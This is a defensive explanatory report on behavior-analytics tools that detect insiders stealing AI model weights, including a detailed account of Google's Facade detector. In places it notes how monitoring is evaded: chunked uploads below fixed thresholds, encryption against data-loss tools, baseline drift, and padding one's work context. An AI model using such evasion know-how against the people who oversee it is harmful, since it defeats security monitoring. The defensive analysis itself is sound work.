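# User and Entity Behavior Analytics Against Insiders at AI Developers

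## Insiders, model weights and behavior analytics

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) is security software that uses logs to model the normal behavior of people, accounts and machines, and flags departures from it. Companies buy it mostly to find employees who abuse their access and intruders who have taken over an employee's account. Ordinary defenses have little basis for detecting either, because the password is correct and the account has permission.

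Insider theft is especially hard to detect at companies that develop advanced AI, because their most valuable asset is a set of files that some staff open, move and copy in their normal work. Alerts about unusual behavior are useful there only to the extent that a theft looks different from that work.

### Three kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes former staff, vendors and printer technicians. UEBA covers a narrower group because it needs an account that leaves traces in logs. A credentialed insider is someone who misuses access the organization gave them, or whose valid account another person uses.

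Malicious employees act on purpose, for money, out of a grievance or for a cause. Some have outside help. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), which studied how to protect AI models from theft, points out that a recruiter can hide who he works for and fit his story to the employee's beliefs. If the employee thinks the company is too secretive, for example, the recruiter can present the theft as a step toward openness.

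Careless employees mean no harm but lose a storage device, send a document to the wrong address or leave a storage folder open to the internet. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to them.

The last kind is an outsider using a valid account, typically someone who tricked the owner into giving up a password. CISA's typology has no separate class for this and counts an employee's click on a malicious link as an accident. Industry sources usually treat it separately. Security Magazine calls these cases "compromised insiders", and Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) has a category for credential thieves.

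The Ponemon study covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, carelessness cost each organization $10.3 million a year on average, malice $4.7 million and credential theft $4.5 million. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, sponsored the study. Every organization in it had suffered at least one material incident, so the figures don't measure how common such incidents are. They are also averages over many kinds of business, and at an AI developer a single malicious theft could do more damage than years of misdirected email.

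A baseline, the learned description of normal behavior against which the software compares new activity, helps detect some kinds of insider more than others. An outsider using a stolen account usually doesn't know the owner's habits and soon does something the owner never does. A malicious employee can hide by keeping to their own usual habits. A careless employee may do the damage with one click in an otherwise normal day. Logs alone are seldom enough to tell which of these has happened. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says that malice, error and a hijacked account are very hard to tell apart when the credentials are legitimate.

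The weaknesses of UEBA affect the three kinds of insider differently. Baseline drift, the gradual change in what the system treats as normal as it relearns from recent behavior, mainly helps malicious employees, who can act over months and know their own routine. Theft that resembles ordinary research is also mostly their method, though an outsider who takes over a researcher's account gets some of the same cover. False alarms affect people who did nothing wrong. Careless employees are a borderline case, since an alert may correctly identify what they did but wrongly suggest malice. Service accounts, which are used by software rather than by a named person, and AI agents mostly raise the problem of the hijacked account, although Booth and Security Magazine already count both as possible insiders in their own right.

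### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model, adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, made during or after training. Long training runs produce many checkpoints, partly so that a crash doesn't erase the progress made, and researchers make further copies for experiments. RAND warns that untracked copies can build up inside a company's own network in this way. A thief can therefore target whichever copy is least guarded, provided it comes from late enough in training.

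Training a model produces its weights, so someone who steals them avoids the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

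A single stolen copy of a model's weights is a complete loss because the developer cannot revoke it the way it could cancel a stolen password. The original file stays in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The developer's protections against misuse (usage monitoring, blocked requests, suspended accounts) largely operate on its own servers, and a thief running a private copy avoids all of them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

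A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each fills two terabytes, and a transfer that large is hard to hide. But an alarm set to the size of the full file would miss the theft of a compressed or partial copy. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits, which shrinks the same model to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of specialized parts, only some of which are used for any given input, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

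Early detection matters more for the theft of model weights than for most insider incidents. Organizations in the Ponemon study took 67 days on average to contain an incident. Stopping a series of fraudulent payments on day 67 still saves money. A late alert cannot undo the theft of a set of weights, though it can identify the culprit and perhaps prevent a second theft.

### Access control, fixed rules and data loss prevention

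UEBA is used alongside older tools. To see what each contributes, suppose a researcher who tests new models decides to send a checkpoint to her personal cloud storage.

Access control determines which accounts may open which files. If an insider's job is to test models, her account already has access to them. A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition holds, such as an upload of more than 100 gigabytes to an outside address. She can avoid that alert by uploading a model checkpoint in 90-gigabyte pieces. Data loss prevention software inspects outgoing transfers for confidential labels, known file types or forbidden destinations, and can block what it finds. If she encrypts the checkpoint first, inspecting the contents reveals much less.

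UEBA compares the transfer with her past behavior and with that of her peer group, the people who have similar roles or work with her, so it doesn't need a preset limit or a recognizable file. A transfer of 5 gigabytes will stand out if she has never sent anything outside the company. But if she sends data to an outside partner every Friday, even 90 gigabytes may not stand out on that day.

The tools overlap in practice. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018), from the technology research firm Gartner, describes companies using UEBA to sort the many alerts that data loss prevention produces. It also reports that UEBA products run signatures and fixed rules alongside their statistical models, since rules are an easy way to catch known threats.

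RAND gives anomaly detection a similar supporting role. It sets out five levels of security for model weights and introduces automated anomaly detection at the third, which is meant to stop insiders and criminal gangs. Its examples concern traffic more than people, such as jumps in data volume, long connections, and large amounts of model output that no human could read. RAND lists anomaly detection among its measures but not among the most important steps against insiders. Those steps are cutting the number of people with access, limiting those who keep access to interfaces that make copying hard, and building several independent layers of defense.

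All of this software also depends on what reaches the logs, and an insider can do harm that the logs don't record. For example, Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that an OpenAI engineer was charged over an audio recorder hidden in a conference room.

### From Denning to Gartner

The idea behind UEBA is much older than the name. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that keeps a profile of each user's past behavior, compares every new audit record with the relevant profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. The model does not depend on the type of computer or the type of attack. UEBA products still run essentially this loop, and baseline drift arises in the updating step.

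Commercial products were first called "user behavior analytics". According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, Gartner added "entity" in 2015 to cover machines such as servers and routers. The Gartner analyst Avivah Litan wrote the first guide under the new name. Varonis (2015), a vendor, quoted the guide's advice to prefer products that profile users together with their peer groups and devices.

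By 2018, Sadowski and colleagues expected UEBA to stop being a separate market by 2021 and to survive as a feature of other security products. IBM describes UEBA as often included in companies' log-analysis, device-protection and identity-management software, which fits that forecast.

In the 2018 guide, Sadowski and colleagues judged profiling and machine learning "still not sufficiently proven" for privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, whose work can be so irregular that a baseline describes it poorly. They advised companies to keep writing their own rules for such people. At an AI developer, a researcher with access to model weights can easily belong to all three groups. The warning is eight years old and methods have developed since, so it is a reason to examine newer tests closely, but it doesn't show that newer methods fail.

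### One log entry, from server to analyst

One step earlier in the example, the invented researcher reads the checkpoint. At 11:40 on a Tuesday night, her account copies 600 gigabytes from the company's model storage to a research machine.

*Collection.* The storage server logs the account, time, file, number of bytes and receiving machine. The UEBA system gathers this entry along with records from login servers, firewalls and laptops. It also adds context that the server lacks, such as the account holder's team and role. IBM lists personnel systems among the usual sources, because they show who has given notice.

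*Comparison.* The system compares the event with her baseline. If she normally reads two checkpoints a week, in the daytime, and her peer group reads up to ten at all hours, the event is unusual for her but normal for her team. Sadowski and colleagues found that some products needed at least 30 days of data, and sometimes 90, to build a baseline, although a company can shorten the wait by feeding in old logs. For a new employee, the system has little besides the peer group to use for comparison.

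The comparison produces an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an action or a person's recent activity is relative to the baseline. Many products use a scale from 0 to 100, but their formulas vary. Related events can raise the score. A late-night file read may score low by itself but much higher if the same person plugged in a new storage drive an hour earlier.

If the score passes a threshold or ranks among the day's highest, the system raises an alert and adds the case to the security team's queue.

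*Investigation.* An analyst opens the case and looks for an innocent explanation. The user may well have had a deadline on Wednesday, a failed job to restart, or a request from her manager. A system that has learned only what is normal can report that an event is abnormal, but it cannot supply this explanation. Sadowski and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether the event is bad. Some products then feed the analyst's answer back into the model, so that the next late-night restart scores lower.

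### Counting misses and false alarms

Three measures describe how well such a system works. In an example with invented counts, an AI developer has 100,000 harmless person-days (2,000 employees over 50 working days) and five more on which somebody was stealing.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful person-days | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless person-days | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

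The false positive rate is the share of harmless events, or harmless people per day, that the system flags. If it flags 1,000 out of 100,000, the rate is 1%. Recall is the share of real attacks, or attackers, that it flags. If it flags 4 out of 5, recall is 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. With these 4 real attacks and 1,000 false alarms, precision is 4 out of 1,004, or about 0.4%.

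Theft is so rare that a system can clear 99% of harmless days, flag most of the harmful ones and still be wrong in 249 alerts out of 250. With 20,000 harmless days for every harmful one, wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless days produces 200 false alerts for each harmful day.

The table works out to about 20 alerts per working day. Suppose the audit budget, the number of people or events that analysts can investigate in a day, is five. Over the 50 days, they investigate 250 of the 1,004 alerts. If the queue is in no useful order, they can expect to reach one of the four real ones, which cuts recall from 80% to 20%. Good ranking can recover much of that loss, and so can a lower false positive rate. At 0.01%, there would be ten false alarms in the whole period, and precision would rise to 4 in 14 if recall before triage stayed at 80%. That recall often falls, however, because a threshold high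 enough to suppress the harmless alerts also suppresses some of the real ones.

Recall also depends on whether it is counted by day or by attacker. If all five harmful days belong to one thief, the system flagged that person, and recall by attacker is 100%. But the day it missed may have been the first, and the thief may have taken the weights that night.

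## How a baseline is built and an action is scored

### What the logs record

Each kind of log that feeds a baseline leaves something out.

*Logins* show an account, a time, a device and usually a location, but they don't identify the person using the account. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) notes that one employee may hold several accounts, and several people may share one. In *Fighting Malicious Insider Threats with Data Science*, the security vendor Exabeam describes how its own product merges accounts that seem to belong to the same employee, because activity that looks normal in each account can look abnormal when combined. Logins also don't show what happened next. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a set of simulated company records for testing detectors, includes "ghost logins", which succeed but lead to no further activity, so a system can find them only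 by checking for missing events. Login records can also go missing. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that nine months of login events from 2025 never reached one of Microsoft's own monitoring products.

*File and repository access* logs record which account opened what, and when. They are so large that detectors often discard detail. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's insider-threat detector, which ignores a file's contents and whether the employee viewed, ran or shared it, and keeps only one access per person and file in each two-hour period. An employee who reads a checkpoint forty times in an hour can therefore leave the same trace as one who opens it once.

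*Job submissions* come from the scheduler that allocates a computing cluster's resources. Its log typically records who submitted a job and how many processors they requested, but not what the program did with the files it opened. A job that only tests a checkpoint therefore looks much like one that also writes a copy elsewhere. If jobs run under a shared service account, the file reads appear under that account rather than the researcher's.

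*Data transfers* are the most direct evidence of theft. For transfers out of Amazon's cloud storage, Microsoft's log-analysis product Sentinel compares the volume, frequency and number of files with past behavior. Kantchelian and colleagues object that alarms based on volume catch only egregious thefts, after the fact, and miss the theft of one valuable document. This objection is weaker for a full set of model weights, which is large, than for a page of training secrets. Transfer logs also mix transfers made by people with those made by programs. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* lists file-synchronization software among the innocent causes of an unusual-download alert.

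*Badge records* show when someone entered a building but not what they did inside, and they don't cover people who work from home. They help mainly when combined with other records, for instance to show that an account logged in at a desk in an office its owner hadn't entered. Microsoft doesn't list them among the inputs to Sentinel's behavior analytics.

### One person's baseline

The simplest baseline is an average and a measure of spread for one quantity. Let *x* be the gigabytes a researcher reads today, *m* the mean of her recent daily totals, and *s* their standard deviation, which measures how far her days typically lie from the mean. The anomaly score is

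*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

and the system raises an alert when *z* exceeds a set number, commonly 3.

Suppose a researcher who works mostly with small models reads 40, 55, 35, 60, 50, 45, 65, 50, 40 and 60 gigabytes over ten working days. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so an alert line three standard deviations above the mean is at 80 gigabytes. A day of 75 gigabytes scores 2.5 and raises no alert. If she copies a 600-gigabyte checkpoint, that day scores at least 55.

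The mean and spread are "running" figures because the system recalculates them as new days arrive. It can drop the oldest day each time, or it can let old days fade gradually:

new *m* = (1 − *a*) × old *m* + *a* × *x*

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses an exponentially weighted moving average of each user's logins and downloads. If the weight *a* is 0.1, today's total makes up a tenth of the new mean, and each earlier day counts for a little less than the day after it.

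Even a threshold of 3 can produce false alerts every day. If daily totals followed a bell curve, an employee's harmless activity would exceed it about once in 740 days. At a company with 2,000 employees, that comes to 2.7 false alerts a day from a single measure, and Sentinel alone makes more than thirty kinds of comparison. Real totals also tend to have more extreme days than a bell curve would have.

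Irregular work causes the opposite problem. The researcher in the earlier example reads two checkpoints a week. If each is 600 gigabytes and she reads 50 gigabytes on each of her other days, her ten-day mean is 270 gigabytes and her standard deviation is 284, which puts the alert line at about 1,120. Her late-night copy of 600 gigabytes scores only 1.2 because the amount is normal for her, even though the hour is unusual.

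Many log fields, such as the machine, country or application, record categories rather than amounts. For these, a system can count how often each value has occurred and treat rare values as anomalous. Exabeam does this with histograms. Sentinel reduces much of it to yes-or-no checks that cover different periods. It looks back 180 days to decide whether a user has opened a resource for the first time, but only 10 days to decide whether the resource is uncommon for that user. It looks back 90 days for a new country and 30 for a new browser. Sentinel then scores each activity from 0 to 10.

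### The same day against the team

A peer-group baseline uses the same formula with the team's mean and standard deviation instead of the individual's. A patent on USPTO.report claims both calculations for the same user, each using a time-weighted history.

Either score can be higher than the other. In the next example, the other members of a research team read an average of 120 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 40. The small-model researcher starts a larger experiment, while a colleague who tests the company's biggest models has an ordinary day.

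| | Read today | Own mean (spread) | Own score | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model researcher | 150 GB | 50 (10) | 10 | 0.75 |
| Tester of large models | 330 GB | 300 (60) | 0.5 | 5.25 |

Her day is unusual for her but normal for the team, while his is normal for him but unusual for the team. A system that alerts when either score is high flags both of them falsely, and one that requires both scores to be high flags neither. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* gives a sample search of the stricter kind, for failed logins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers. But the stricter rule also lets a thief do anything that is normal for the team, so the small-model researcher could take up to 240 gigabytes a day, nearly five times her usual amount, without an alert.

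A user's score depends heavily on who counts as a peer. Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user by shared security groups and mailing lists, and gives small groups more weight, so a six-person project list counts for more than a list of all engineers. *Wavelet-Aware Anomaly Detection in Multi-Channel User Logs* (2026) uses a much broader comparison. It counts each type of behavior in each time slot, then standardizes the count with the mean and standard deviation of all the normal examples in its training data. In *Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) instead train a separate model for every user, because they argue that one shared model struggles to detect subtle misuse. Separate models seem right for people with long, steady records, but for anyone else they have very little data to learn from.

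### Autoencoders and sequence models

Scoring each measure separately misses unusual combinations. Li and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses a removable drive after work and also uploads files to WikiLeaks.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers train it only on normal activity, so it learns to rebuild that activity well. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, for example the average of (*x* − *x̂*)² over all measures, where *x* is the observed value and *x̂* is the rebuilt value. Consider a researcher who often works late and often copies checkpoints, but has never copied them late. If the researcher does copy them late one night, neither measure is unusual by itself, but the network may rebuild the combination badly, which raises the score.

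Most activity counts from office logs are zero, so an ordinary autoencoder can reduce its average error just by getting better at predicting inactivity. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, divide each user's history into windows of one to four days, split the windows into shorter time buckets, and count each kind of activity in each bucket. Their autoencoder treats whether a bucket had any activity separately from how much it had. It measures errors in the amount only where there was some activity, then combines the two errors in a weighted sum. Brief attacks showed up mainly as activity where there is usually none, while the amount of activity also helped reveal longer ones.

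This method still has two drawbacks. The counts don't record the order of events within a bucket, so opening a checkpoint, encrypting it and uploading it looks the same as doing those things in any other order. Beadles and Cain also chose the weights by trying combinations on test data with known attacks, and a developer that has never caught a thief has no such data.

Sequence models keep the order of events by treating a log somewhat like a sentence and predicting each event from the ones before it. Each event's score is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that event. An event with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Older models use recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which carry a memory forward from event to event. Newer ones use transformers, the design behind today's language models.

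*MV-Gate* (2026) identifies a weakness in sequence models, which learn what happens but are insensitive to how abnormally often it happens. For instance, a tenth checkpoint read is easy to predict after nine in a row, even if ten in one morning is highly unusual. *MV-Gate* therefore feeds simple statistics into a transformer, such as whether an action is rare, new, back after a long gap or suddenly more frequent. These statistics restore information that the running mean already measured.

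An alert from an autoencoder is harder to explain than one based on a *z* score. With a *z* score, the analyst can see that an employee read 600 gigabytes and usually reads 50. With an autoencoder, the analyst can see which counts the model reconstructed badly, but the reason lies in relationships among many measures that nobody wrote down. If the score covers a whole day, the analyst may not know which action caused the alert. *ADSAGE* (2020) scores every event separately to address this. Some statistical models are easier to interpret. Li and colleagues report that hidden Markov models, which explain a series of actions by a small number of unseen states, help experts analyze a case afterward but require heavy computation and are poor at early detection.

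### Language models that read logs

Researchers have recently tried giving the logs to language models. For example, Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, writes out each day of a worker's activity as text and fine-tunes a language model on the days of workers with no recorded misuse. The score for a new day is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token, so a day scores high when the model predicts its text poorly.

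A day's text can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to behavior. In Angdembay's experiments, the text also contained profile fields, such as the worker's place in the organization and simulated personality traits, so the score partly measured who the worker was. The experiments used CERT, a widely studied set of simulated company logs with scripted insider incidents. When Angdembay scored the whole text, a day of misuse scored higher than a normal day of the same person about 68% of the time. Scoring only the text about behavior raised this to 85%.

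Looking inside the model for an explanation was also inconclusive. Angdembay found internal features (patterns of neuron activity) that were stronger on days of misuse. Removing five of them made the model predict behavior less well, but its predictions worsened no more on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. In nearly all of 34 runs on seven language models, a modest change in how the test chose its comparison erased more than half of the measured effect of such removals or reversed it. An analyst told that "this feature caused the alert" would therefore have weak grounds for questioning an employee.

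Another method uses language models to judge activity in words. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) use two models, neither trained on examples of attacks. The first reads ten log entries at a time and fills in 17 risk indicators. The second reads a series of these indicators and classifies the activity as benign or malicious. As a personal baseline, the system gives the first model the three most similar windows from the same user's previous 500 windows of activity. This history helped mainly the weaker of the two models they tried.

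An analyst can read the indicators and check them against the log. The indicators are still a model's interpretation and may be wrong.

The method takes a lot of computation. The logs of just 99 simulated users produced 3.4 million overlapping windows, and Alghamdi and colleagues considered it impractical to run the models on all of them. They ran the models on 9,571 windows selected from around the known attacks. A real security team doesn't know where the attacks are, so it would need a less computationally intensive detector to choose the windows, and any theft that detector missed would never reach the language model. For now the method looks better suited to examining alerts than to generating them.

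### From single scores to a person's risk score

Analysts investigate people more often than single events, so most systems combine the scores. The simplest way is to add points. In an example from *AI-Driven IRM* (2025), a user moves five files at 4 points each. An unknown network address, work outside business hours, and a device that breaks company policy each add 5 points. That makes 35, and a multiplier of 1.1 for the user's role brings the total to 38.5.

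This arithmetic is easy to follow, but someone who moves fifty files in the same circumstances gets 215 points before the multiplier, even though moving fifty files may be part of that person's job. Software can inflate the score further, because one click can produce many log entries. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that loading a single web address can trigger many more requests.

Simply adding up a user's file scores can be misleading. In an invented example, a busy engineer opens 200 ordinary files that score 0.1 each, for a total of 20. A thief opens two ordinary files that also score 0.1 each, and three unusual ones from unrelated projects that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The thief's total is only 2.6, so the engineer goes to the top of the queue.

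Averaging doesn't solve this. The thief's average is 0.52, well above the engineer's 0.1, but if the thief opens another 95 ordinary files it drops to 0.12. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore want a score that harmless activity cannot lower. They group a person's similar actions into clusters, take the highest score in each cluster, and add those:

risk score = sum over clusters of (highest anomaly score in the cluster)

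If the engineer's 200 files form four clusters, the engineer now scores 0.4. The thief scores 2.5, because the three unusual files each form their own cluster and the ordinary ones form another. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that an extra action can still lower the total in some cases.

The score rises with the variety of files a person accesses, so the method is better suited to finding an employee who browses other teams' projects than one who steals model weights. Checkpoints from one project, opened by the same few people, would probably fall into one cluster, so copying fifty of them would add little more to the score than copying one. A developer would also want a separate measure of how much is copied.

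Time raises the same problem as volume. If a theft happens on three days in a month, averaging over the month hides it. Beadles and Cain found that giving most weight to a person's most extreme time windows was enough to detect long attacks, without modeling how one window leads to the next.

Vendors also adjust the points. Exabeam starts with values set by experts and changes them according to how often an alert occurs across the company and in the user's own history. It also predicts whether a user was likely to open a particular system eventually, and if so gives no points for the first visit. Both adjustments should help busy people, but the second could also help an insider whose target is a system that people in that job are expected to use.

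### New hires and team changes

Some products raise no alerts about a new employee until they have built a baseline. Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies* puts the wait at 30 days of activity. Microsoft waits seven days for most alerts about individual users, but generally 21 to 45 days for alerts about unusual file access, which are the closest to the theft of weights. Sentinel marks accounts less than 30 days old as new, which warns the analyst but doesn't supply the missing history.

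Comparison with a peer group only partly makes up for a new employee's lack of history. New researchers spend their first weeks reading documentation, copying code repositories and trying out models, which their colleagues did long ago. Compared with the team, an honest newcomer may look like someone collecting material to steal. If the company suppresses those alerts, a person who joined in order to steal can collect material for several weeks without being flagged.

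Changing teams can be worse, because the existing baseline describes the wrong job. Suppose the small-model researcher moves to the group that tests large models and begins reading 600 gigabytes a day. Her first day there scores 55. With a ten-day window, that day raises the alert line from 80 gigabytes to about 627, so her second day triggers no alert. The system gives one false alert and then almost no protection, although it has only one day of data on her new work.

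Current information about a person's role can shorten the gap. Google's system compares each action with the employee's job type and working contacts, which it updates daily. Kantchelian and colleagues report that this lets it handle new users and team changes without retraining. The contacts come partly from shared meetings and code reviews. A newcomer has few of either in the first week, so the system relies mainly on job type, manager and budget unit.

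## Google's Facade detector: design and test results

Companies rarely publish details of the detectors they run on their own staff. The fullest public account is of Facade, which Google has used since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues released a paper on it in 2024 and published a revised version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. The main test results are the same in both versions, but the revision lists several more limitations, including that Facade doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents.

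Google's *A summer of security* says Facade processes billions of events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues report that in its first weeks of use, Facade uncovered several high-profile malicious events that nobody had suspected, including early reconnaissance for an attack. They don't say how many insiders it has caught since then, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from one staged exercise.

Facade's designers wanted a detector that needs only ten investigations a day at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They also wanted to train it without examples of attacks, because real cases are rare and the next one will probably involve different people, targets and methods. Facade is meant to detect rogue employees, employees tricked by outsiders, and employee accounts taken over by outsiders. The design assumes that in each case the account's activity will be unusual for someone with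 that role and access.

### How Facade describes people and resources

Facade scores events that each pair a person with a resource, such as a document. Kantchelian and colleagues call the description of the person the *context* and the description of the resource the *action*.

The context consists mostly of a weighted list of coworkers. People who share many meetings with the employee get more weight, but large meetings count for less, so a weekly one-on-one counts far more than a company-wide presentation. Facade ignores meetings marked private. Code reviews, in which one programmer checks another's work, count for more if they are frequent and recent. People with the same manager also go on the list, and those who share only a manager's manager get half the weight. Everyone in the same budget unit counts equally. The context also includes the employee's type of job and roughly how long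 they have worked at Google.

Facade describes the resource in an action by who has used it before. If Ana accounts for 60% of the past visits to a document and Ben for 40%, the document's description is "Ana 0.6, Ben 0.4". Facade can therefore handle a document that didn't exist during training, once somebody has opened it. This is useful at a large company, where files come and go much faster than employees do.

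The tested version of Facade covers three kinds of resources: documents and other files, database tables, and internal websites and services. Facade needs a fixed identifier for each resource to collect its history. A document has its own identifier, but Facade identifies a request from one program to another only by the names of the service and the requested operation.

This could be a serious gap for model weights. If researchers read checkpoints through an internal storage service, the same identifier might cover every checkpoint they read. Google also drops any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day, because it considers such resources uninteresting for security, and that rule could remove a popular storage service entirely. AI researchers also do much of their work by typing commands directly into a computer. These commands have no obvious identifier, and Kantchelian and colleagues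 list them as an open problem.

### Two networks and a distance

A neural network called the context tower converts the description of the person into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Action towers, one for each kind of resource, convert resources into embeddings in the same space. Video services use this two-tower design to recommend the videos closest to a viewer. Facade instead looks for people who have opened resources far from their own position.

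The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings. Facade scales every embedding to length 1, so if **u** is the person's embedding and **v** is the resource's, the score is

*f* = 1 − **u** · **v**

where **u** · **v** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. None of the numbers is negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an AI researcher has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), her team's experiment log has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the plan for an unreleased phone has (0, 0.6, 0.8). The log scores 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, while the phone plan scores 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Real embeddings usually have many more than three numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

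Since the towers work separately, Google can store the embeddings and score a pair that has never occurred. It could use this to warn a manager who is about to give someone access to a file that person would be unlikely to open.

An employee can influence part of their own context. An employee who wants another team's files could schedule meetings with its members or review their code, which would move the employee's embedding closer to the team's. Kantchelian et al. argue that coworkers would notice this and wonder about it. That is plausible for an engineer who suddenly starts inviting chip designers to meetings, but less so for a researcher whose job already involves many teams.

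### Training on mismatched pairs

Google has logs of billions of ordinary events and almost no examples of theft. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore make artificial anomalies by pairing the context of one event with the action from another, such as an accountant's context with a chip designer's file access. The networks learn to score these mismatched pairs higher than genuine ones.

Facade's loss function, which measures the networks' error during training, imposes a penalty when a genuine pair scores too high relative to a mismatched one. For large errors, the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, so a few wrongly labeled examples cannot dominate the training.

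Some labels are certain to be wrong, because the procedure can swap the contexts of two people who do the same job on the same team, and the resulting "anomaly" is just normal work. When Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately replaced up to 5% of the mismatched pairs with genuine ones, detection got slightly better, perhaps because the wrong labels kept the networks from becoming overconfident. Performance clearly fell, however, when 1% or more of the supposedly genuine pairs were really mismatched, although that would require the logs to attribute at least one event in a hundred to the wrong person. Facade also still detected some attacks when the team added attack events to the training data, and when it used a model a year old.

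The networks can also learn a shortcut. A web request often contains a login cookie or other data that identifies the sender. If both the action tower and the context tower received that identity, the system could separate genuine from mismatched pairs almost perfectly just by checking whether the identities matched. That check would be useless in practice, because the identities match in every real event, including every theft. Timestamps in both towers' inputs can cause the same problem.

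Google's engineers therefore remove such clues from the descriptions. When they choose the model's settings, they also test it on data from a later period and on users or resources absent from the training data. They hold out a random half of all users and resources for this purpose.

### What a high score means

Kantchelian and colleagues prove a theorem about the ranking that this kind of training produces in an idealized case. Let *P*(*a*) be the share of all events that involve action *a*, *P*(*c*) the share that involve context *c*, and *P*(*a*, *c*) the share that combine the two. The *lift* of the pair is

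lift(*a*, *c*) = *P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*))

The bottom of the fraction is how often the pair would occur if people chose resources without regard to their jobs. A lift of 1 means that the pair is exactly that common. A lift of 8 means that it is eight times as common, and a lift of 0.1 means that it is a tenth as common. According to the theorem, the best possible scoring function ranks pairs in reverse order of lift:

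*f*(*a*, *c*) < *f*(*a*′, *c*′) exactly when lift(*a*, *c*) > lift(*a*′, *c*′)

The proof compares how often an action *a* and a context *c* appear together in the genuine and the mismatched training examples. The pair has frequency *P*(*a*, *c*) among the genuine examples and *P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*) among the mismatched ones, because the mismatching procedure draws the action and the context independently. The scoring function must give the pair the same score in both cases. The score with the smallest expected penalty depends only on the ratio of the first frequency to the second, called the lift, and falls as the lift rises. With logistic loss and equal weight on both kinds of example, that score is −log(lift).

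In an invented example, a company logs 10,000 events, of which researchers produce 1,000 and salespeople 2,000.

| Event | Times this group did it | Times anyone did it | Lift | −log(lift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher opens experiment notes | 80 | 100 | 8 | −2.1 |
| Salesperson opens experiment notes | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Researcher opens an old research memo | 2 | 2 | 10 | −2.3 |
| Researcher opens the cafeteria menu | 200 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 |

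The salesperson opening the experiment notes and the researcher opening the old memo are equally rare events, at 2 in 10,000 each. A detector based only on rarity would flag both. Ranking by lift puts the salesperson's event at the top and the researcher's at the bottom, because only researchers ever open the memo. Dividing by *P*(*c*) also keeps employees with unusual jobs from looking suspicious just because few people resemble them.

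The theorem assumes a finite set of actions and contexts, a scoring function that can give each pair any score, and a strictly convex loss, meaning one whose graph curves everywhere. Facade has limited data, its score must lie between 0 and 1, and its loss function has straight stretches. The theorem therefore describes the goal of the training but doesn't guarantee the ranking that Google gets.

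Facade looks for access that is unusual for the user. A team that works on a checkpoint every day has a high lift with that checkpoint, so its members get low scores for opening it.

### From trillions of events to ten people

The year of logs used for the tested model contained about 10 trillion actions, or roughly 27 billion a day. Google merged repeated accesses and dropped the most widely used resources, which left about 10 billion actions. It also drops the first access to any new resource, because Facade describes a resource by its past users and a new one has none.

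At that scale, even a very good scoring function makes many mistakes. To remove some of them, Facade discards a high-scoring event if at least *m* other people with similar contexts did something similar at about the same time. "Similar" means that the distance between the two embeddings is below a set limit. For example, if eight people join a project on Monday and all open its documents for the first time, each may get a high score, but the shared timing suggests a business reason.

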